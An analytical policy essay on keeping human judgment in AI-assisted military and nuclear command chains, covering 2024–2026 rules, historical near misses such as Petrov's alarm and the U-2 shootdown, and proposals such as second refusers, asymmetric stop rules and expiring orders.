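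All these models are also older than those the armed forces could buy by the end of 2026, and a military system would have its own instructions and data. The results are therefore more useful as a list of things to test than as a forecast. The most useful test would measure how reading a model's recommendation affects an officer's decision. Slovic's survey found that adding a less deadly nuclear strike to the choices won over people who had rejected a deadlier one. A model that drafts the list of options could have a similar effect without recommending anything.

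### The case for decision support

People working without AI also miss things. On the first day of the war with Iran, in late February 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. Many critics blamed AI, and the senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

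According to a *Los Angeles Times* account cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the investigation found two main failures: staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note that one target was a school, and the systems holding the information did not communicate with each other. Software is well suited to finding such notes. A program that searched every database for objections to a target might have found this one in seconds, and it would not have tired after checking hundreds of other targets.

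This is a strong argument for decision support that looks for reasons *not* to strike, but a weaker defence of the system the military was using. Keating reports that Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, upgraded it to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, but only after the attack.

Software can also combine more information than staff could read in time. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven now takes in more than 179 streams of data. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Anthropic's Claude and similar tools have flagged possible targets for commanders in Iran far faster than people could. During a missile warning, this ability could help staff compare data from satellites, radars and past false alarms within seconds.

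A fuller picture doesn't always lead to restraint, though. If software had given General Perroots every report on the Soviet air forces in 1983, but not the reason for their alert, it could have made a dangerous response more likely.

For nuclear decisions, the most attractive argument for AI is that it saves time. If software cut three minutes from the assessment of a warning, a president with less than ten minutes to decide could use them to wait for radar data or ask another question. But someone has to reserve those minutes for thinking. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check them declined. If 100 reviewers each worked ten hours a day, they could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets, but only 12 minutes on each of 5,000.

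Nuclear warning may be partly protected from this, because faster software does not increase the number of warnings that need a response. The danger there is that planners would come to rely on the faster assessment and expect the president to decide sooner.

### What a person needs in order to disagree

The officials who stopped the boarding had time to look again. A ship moves slowly and stays visible, so an hour's delay would probably have done little harm. A reviewer with a few minutes for each target may catch an obvious mismatch but not be able to trace an old map to its source. Reviewers also need that time before delay starts to look like failure. Once aircraft are in the air, an officer who asks for another hour has to justify interrupting an operation that everyone else believes is necessary.

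Time helps little unless people have something to check the AI's answer against. The officials could return to the intelligence behind the chatbot's conclusion. A second summary from the same chatbot would not have been a substitute, and another company's model might have misread the same material in the same way. A useful second source must reach the person deciding by a different route, such as through an analyst who reads the original intercepts without first seeing the AI's answer. This takes a lot of work, and no force could do it for 5,000 targets a day, but it would be much easier for the small number of actions that could start a war with a nuclear power.

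People also need to know that an AI system was involved and how it tends to fail. Petrov distrusted his satellite warning partly because he knew the satellites were new. Nobody reading the ship report could apply that kind of knowledge without being told that a chatbot had identified the cargo. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced by AI. A label on the report would have been a simple first step. When a model makes a recommendation, the staff could also repeat the question and show the officer how often it gave the same answer.

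Such knowledge should make people more selective in their doubts, because rejecting good advice can also be deadly. If the cargo had been real, an official who dismissed the report just because AI wrote it might have let nuclear components through. Horowitz and Kahn's least experienced participants leaned slightly towards that mistake. An officer who knows that a system is good at tracking ships but poor at reading manifests can accept the tracking in a report and question its description of the cargo.

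Finally, an officer must be able to raise a doubt without being punished. Major Hering lost his career for asking a question, and Petrov believed that investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat. Since January 2026 Hegseth has been pressing the armed forces to become "AI-first", and an analyst who keeps asking for slower checks could look like an obstacle to that policy. Protection would have to cover reasonable doubts that turn out to be wrong, because officers can't know when they speak up whether they will be proved right.

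An armed force could test whether its staff can really disagree by putting known errors into some of the reports they review and counting how many they catch. The results would be better evidence of that ability than a rule that a human must approve every strike. But the false attack warning of November 1979 came from test software that leaked onto live screens, so the force would have to keep the planted errors well away from anyone who could send aircraft to meet a ship.

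## Which links should stay human

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). That sentence is the whole nuclear commitment, and it keeps only one link human, the decision to use the weapons. Both governments could honor the commitment while software detected the missiles, judged whether the attack was real, drew up the options and carried out the one the president chose.

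### What the rules cover

American law covers links further down the chain. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces a passage of the December 2024 defense act in which Congress made it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". This wording states a policy but doesn't ban anything. Congress named how the weapons work, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision takes "positive human actions". It was much less strict about the earlier links, welcoming AI in early-warning networks and in planning and asking only for "particular care".

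In October 2025, a US representative made the broadest American promise, telling the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that the country would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The representative also reaffirmed a similar commitment made with Britain and France. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* quotes the statement and says Congress enacted the same language, but section 1638 does not contain it.

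"Informing" should cover warning and advice, but the statement does not define which actions are critical. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The promise requires a person to take part in interpreting sensor data only if that work counts as critical rather than routine.

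The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 with *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the UN, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. So none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, and Assembly resolutions do not bind them.

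| Link | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Section 1638, 2024 | American statement, 2025 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing | Not covered | Welcomes AI, with care | A human where the action is critical to informing the president | Human control and oversight of the systems |
| Advising | Not covered | Welcomes AI in planning | A human where the action is critical to informing the president | Not named |
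| Deciding | Human control | The president decides | The president decides | Not named |
| Transmitting | Not covered | AI should not compromise the validation of orders | A human where the action is critical to execution | Human control and oversight of the systems |
| Executing | Not covered | Positive human actions | A human where the action is critical to execution | Not named |

President Trump changed the American rules again on 5 June 2026 with a memorandum on AI in national security, which rescinded Biden's memorandum of October 2024. Biden's memorandum had explicitly prohibited using AI to get around launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The public text of Trump's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons, but a classified annex due within 90 days may. Section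 1638 remains in force because a president cannot repeal a statute.

Trump also gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. No report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had not explained what level is appropriate or who decides.

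Congress may decide which links must stay human. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require weapons to have a means for people to supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month, so the clearest proposed prohibition again covers only the deciding link. By mid-October the full House had passed its own, vaguer version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

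### Four proposals

One possibility is to keep *a human only at the top*. This appeals on democratic grounds because voters can hold a president responsible but did not choose the officers further down. Trump's memorandum refers to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. It doesn't propose removing the people below the president, and no nuclear-armed government has openly proposed doing so, but the Lima statement would allow it. Supporters can also point to Truman and Kennedy, who held back when officers wanted to go further.

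Others want *a second person who can refuse*. Torges's check on the soundness of orders and General Kehler's duty to question an illegal one both support this. Both want at least one informed person between the president and the weapons who may refuse on narrow grounds, without a debate in every missile bunker. Congress's "positive human actions" put people at about the right place but do not give them permission to refuse.

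*Independent human assessment* would protect the warning link. People would continue to judge whether an attack is real, using evidence that AI has not already interpreted. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that human control of the launch decision is not enough, because it isn't clear what control means if leaders depend on AI's assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events.

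Under an *asymmetric rule*, any link in the chain may stop a strike, but only the top may order one. Factory emergency stops work the same way: any worker can press the button, but only a few people can reset it. When nobody is attacking, wrongly stopping a strike is a less serious mistake than wrongly carrying one out, because a president can order a delayed strike the next day but cannot take back a wrong one. The Senate committee's demand for a means of intervention would build part of this rule into weapons, but it doesn't settle how many people may intervene.

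### The order of July 1945

Requiring a human at the top would not by itself have prevented the bombing of Nagasaki, since Truman could have stopped it at any time and his secretary of war had approved the order. The effect of the rule depends on how much one approval can cover. The July order would fully satisfy a rule that let one approval cover a series of attacks. If every attack needed its own approval, somebody would have had to ask Truman about the second bomb. He might still have said yes, but he would at least have known that it was ready.

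The chain of command already included people who could have refused. Spaatz asked for the order in writing and then followed it, and Sweeney had permission to cancel the flight because of the fuel pump. There is no sign that either man thought the order unlawful, so they probably would not have used a right to refuse on legal grounds.

Independent assessment of warnings does not apply here, because there was no warning. A broader version that required someone to report before each attack whether the situation had changed might have helped. On 8 August that person would have had to mention the Soviet declaration of war.

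The asymmetric rule does better, mostly because it reserves each start to the president. Marshall's note did this on 10 August, and it would have covered the second bomb if he had written it a few days earlier. Permission to stop helps little when everybody wants to go ahead, as nearly everyone in the Pacific did, but it might have mattered later. By Groves's account, he and Handy both believed on 13 August that they had no authority to keep delaying the third bomb.

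### Petrov's alarm

With a human only at the top, the Soviet leader would have received the warning directly from the computer at Serpukhov-15, showing five incoming missiles and a high reliability rating. Nobody in the chain would have known how new the satellites were. This arrangement would also have removed the people in the higher command centres, who Podvig is confident would have recognised the error. The Soviet habit of waiting for explosions would still have given some protection if the designers had kept it.

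A second person gets the chance to refuse only after the leader has believed the alarm and ordered a launch. A missile officer who sees only a valid code would be guessing if they refused, but a general at a command centre who can see the radar data could recognise a false alarm. So the person with the power to refuse needs to see the evidence.

Petrov is the model for independent assessment, which worked in his case. He could compare the computer's conclusion with the picture from the sensors. But he also relied on the small number of missiles reported, so exposing a larger false alarm might have required a different kind of sensor.

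The asymmetric rule would let a duty officer halt the response. Letting the same officer suppress the alarm would be dangerous, because a mistaken or disloyal officer could then hide a real attack. The officer should therefore be able to hold back weapons but never information. In 1983 the alarm went up the chain automatically and Petrov reported his doubt along with it, which is roughly the right arrangement.

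### The U-2 over Cuba

The shootdown of 27 October 1962 is the hardest of the three cases because the use of force started near the bottom of the chain and the facts were correct. Generals Grechko and Garbuz were right that an American plane was photographing their positions, so a separate team of assessors would have agreed with them.

The other proposals all let only the top of the chain of command decide to start firing, so all of them forbid what the generals did in 1962. But lacking authorisation from Moscow did not stop the two generals, who agreed with each other to fire. In a case like this, the rule needs to be enforced by a lock, such as one that keeps a missile from firing without a code from Moscow.

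For the Soviets, the drawback of an asymmetric rule is that the plane would have escaped with its photographs. If it had been the first aircraft of an invasion, the batteries would have waited for a code while the bombs fell. Armed forces let local commanders fire in self-defence for this reason, and any workable asymmetric rule for air defence would need the same exception. Officers in the generals' position would then be tempted to stretch it to cover a plane that carried only cameras.

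### What each check costs

Keeping a human only at the top is the fastest arrangement and the one most likely to carry out a valid order. But it leaves only one human check, which a hacker, a false report or the person's own bad judgment could defeat.

Adding a second person who can refuse could lead planners to assign more missiles to a target. According to the Nautilus Institute's description of STRATCOM's testing rules, estimates of the damage an attack would do include the reliability of the weapons, but the reliability of the crews is measured separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that planners also allowed for refusals. A plan requires a 90 percent chance of destroying a target, and one missile offers 92 percent. If its crew would refuse three valid orders in 100, the chance falls to 0.92 × 0.97, or about 89 percent, so the planners assign a second missile from another squadron.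 One crew's refusal then has much less effect, because another missile is still aimed at the same target. A refusal at the command centre, before the message goes out, would stop both missiles, which is a reason to put the power to refuse high in the chain.

The asymmetric rule causes the most trouble if designers apply it everywhere. If each of 20 links wrongly stops one valid order in 100, the chance that a valid order gets through is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. An enemy who captured any one link could also halt the force. Both problems shrink if a stop is only a pause, which a named superior can lift after hearing the reason. An hour's pause does little harm before a first strike with no deadline, but when missiles are 15 minutes away, even a few short pauses could use up all the time the president has.

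The right to stop must be a right to stop force, whatever the order says, because an officer who blocks a recall message stops an order but keeps an attack going. In October 2025 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for both beginning and ending nuclear use. An asymmetric rule could instead let a machine halt an attack, even where it is never allowed to begin one.

Independent assessors can't block orders because they only advise, but their work does take minutes. IDA, which conducted the study of presidential decision time that Congress required, suggests recovering some of that time by getting better at spotting signs of a coming attack before anything is launched, so that staff can start work on the options earlier. The human check could also start then.

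For nuclear forces, these ideas work better in combination. Independent assessment deals with false warnings but does nothing to stop a president who wants to strike first. A senior officer who can refuse offers some protection against that president, but very little against a false alarm that has fooled everyone. Neither would have restrained the generals in Cuba; that required a lock on the weapons. The full asymmetric rule seems too fragile for a force under attack, but it suits decisions about first use quite well, because there is time to answer whoever pressed the button.

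### Orders that run out

The July order had no end date. If it had been set to lapse after 14 days unless Washington renewed it, it would have run out on 8 August, the day before Nagasaki. But a 30-day limit would have covered both bombs. A limit on the number of uses is more dependable, because an order for one bomb would have expired after Hiroshima, whatever the date.

An expiring order can limit how long it lasts, how many attacks it allows, and where they can take place. When the force reaches any of these limits, it stops until someone with authority renews the order. This would deal with the worry, raised in War on the Rocks, that a president's first nuclear order leaves the American system ready for more strikes.

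However, renewal can become a habit, with a busy president signing the same page every two weeks without reconsidering anything. Requiring a short statement of what has changed since the last approval might help, though writing it can become routine for staff too.

Expiry is least suited to retaliation. If authority to answer an attack expired unless leaders renewed it, an enemy could kill them and wait for it to run out. Eisenhower approved his advance instructions to avoid that. Expiry therefore suits first use and offensive operations, while forces meant to survive an attack need some authority that outlasts the president. Jamming can cause a milder version of the problem for drones by blocking renewals. Designers could let a drone that loses contact defend itself and fly home but not choose new targets.

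### Separate data and outside reviews

If one model cleaned up both the satellite and the radar data, the two sources would lose the independence that dual phenomenology requires. The simplest protection is to keep the model away from one of them. A small team could watch the radar returns with older software and report before seeing the model's conclusion. The team would miss things that the model catches, but it would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

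Someone also has to check whether such separations hold in practice. Williams recommends nuclear fail-safe reviews, which she describes as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Since AI may undermine the assumptions behind earlier reviews, a useful one would trace where each model is used, including in ordinary intelligence software that nobody classes as nuclear. It would also look for checks that seem independent but share a model or a source of data.

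A supplier can replace a model in a few weeks, so last year's review may describe a system that no longer exists. A major change of model should probably trigger a new review. Reviewers also need a record of near misses, which the Senate committee's bill would provide through a store of data on failures and unintended behaviour. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds its operational testing office, which would have to check whether the weapons work as expected. Trump's memorandum sensibly requires the Pentagon to review its directive every year, but a department's review of its own rules isn't independent.

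### Where volume changes the answer

These proposals suit nuclear forces because nuclear orders are rare. A president may go a whole term without considering one, so having a general spend an hour on each would take little time overall. Commanders in the middle of the nuclear chain also have little discretion. *3-72 Annex Nuclear Ops*, an older statement of Air Force doctrine, gives subordinate nuclear commanders "very little flexibility" in carrying out a plan, whereas it calls for other commanders to adjust as they go. Automating the middle of a conventional chain could therefore remove more human judgment than automating the middle of a nuclear one.

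It is also happening faster. The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, they expect the defense secretary to delegate existing authorities.

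A person cannot approve every shot in that kind of war. Suppose 200 hostile drones arrive within ten minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to judge each one. That is 100 minutes of work, which ten operators could just manage. Against 2,000 drones, the defenders would need 100 operators, all working without a pause. Software that waited for their approval would let some drones through, and people would die.

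The Pentagon's directive already distinguishes between degrees of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has switched it on, though some let an operator watch and intervene. Tan (2026) argues for updating these definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Other governments use different terms. The Cove, an Australian Army site, records that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while British policy asks for "appropriate human oversight". A government could accept either phrase and still let the software pick each target.

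For a swarm, the human decision has to come earlier and cover more. A commander can set the area, the hours, the kinds of target and the number of attacks, and the machines then act within those limits. This is a standing order, much like the one of July 1945 but shorter, so when it expires matters a great deal. Letting an operator stop an attack also carries less risk here than in a nuclear force, because if one operator wrongly halts one group of drones, the army loses some time in one place and the other groups carry on.

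What an action could start is a better guide to how much care a decision needs than the type of weapon involved. The Soviet generals used an ordinary air-defence missile on the U-2, and the American plan to board a Chinese ship in 2026 involved no nuclear weapon. In October 2024 the head of STRATCOM spoke of "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", which would make the distinction between them even less clear. Software can be left to shoot down a hostile drone over a battlefield within set limits. An attack on a nuclear power's aircraft, ships or warning sensors should go to a person with time to check the evidence. So should any order that turns the force on the country's own people, even if it involves only small drones, since those could be enough to carry out a coup.

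### Why leaders resist

Trump's memorandum protects the government's control of its AI systems. No company may have the power to disable a system that the forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit government use, and that responsibility for AI rests with the chain of command rather than outside regulators. These measures guard against hackers, suppliers and careless subordinates, but none of them gives anyone a way to stop the president.

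Leaders have respectable reasons for preferring it that way, including the usual arguments for sole authority. A government that limits its own command system also can't easily check that others have done the same, because no government will let foreign inspectors examine its nuclear software. That may be part of why none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the UN resolution, even though several had already made their own promises of human control. A less respectable reason is that people seldom expect that they themselves will need to be stopped.

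Rivals have made slow progress toward agreements. Before Trump met Xi in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they reaffirm the Lima statement and discuss how to handle AI errors, perhaps with a hotline. AsiaNews (2026) reported afterwards that the summit had produced nothing concrete on AI. A hotline would still be worth having, since it would take no power from either leader and would have been useful to both governments on the day the Americans nearly boarded that ship.

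Leaders are most likely to accept checks that also protect them. Independent assessment saves a president from acting on a false alarm, and an expiring order prevents generals from using an old signature for a new attack. Truman's halt in August 1945 also benefited him, since it took power from his commanders and gave it to him. A second signature for first use takes power from the president, so Congress would have to pass it and either get the president's signature or override a veto. A president near the end of a final term would have the least to lose by signing, because the limit would mostly bind their successor.
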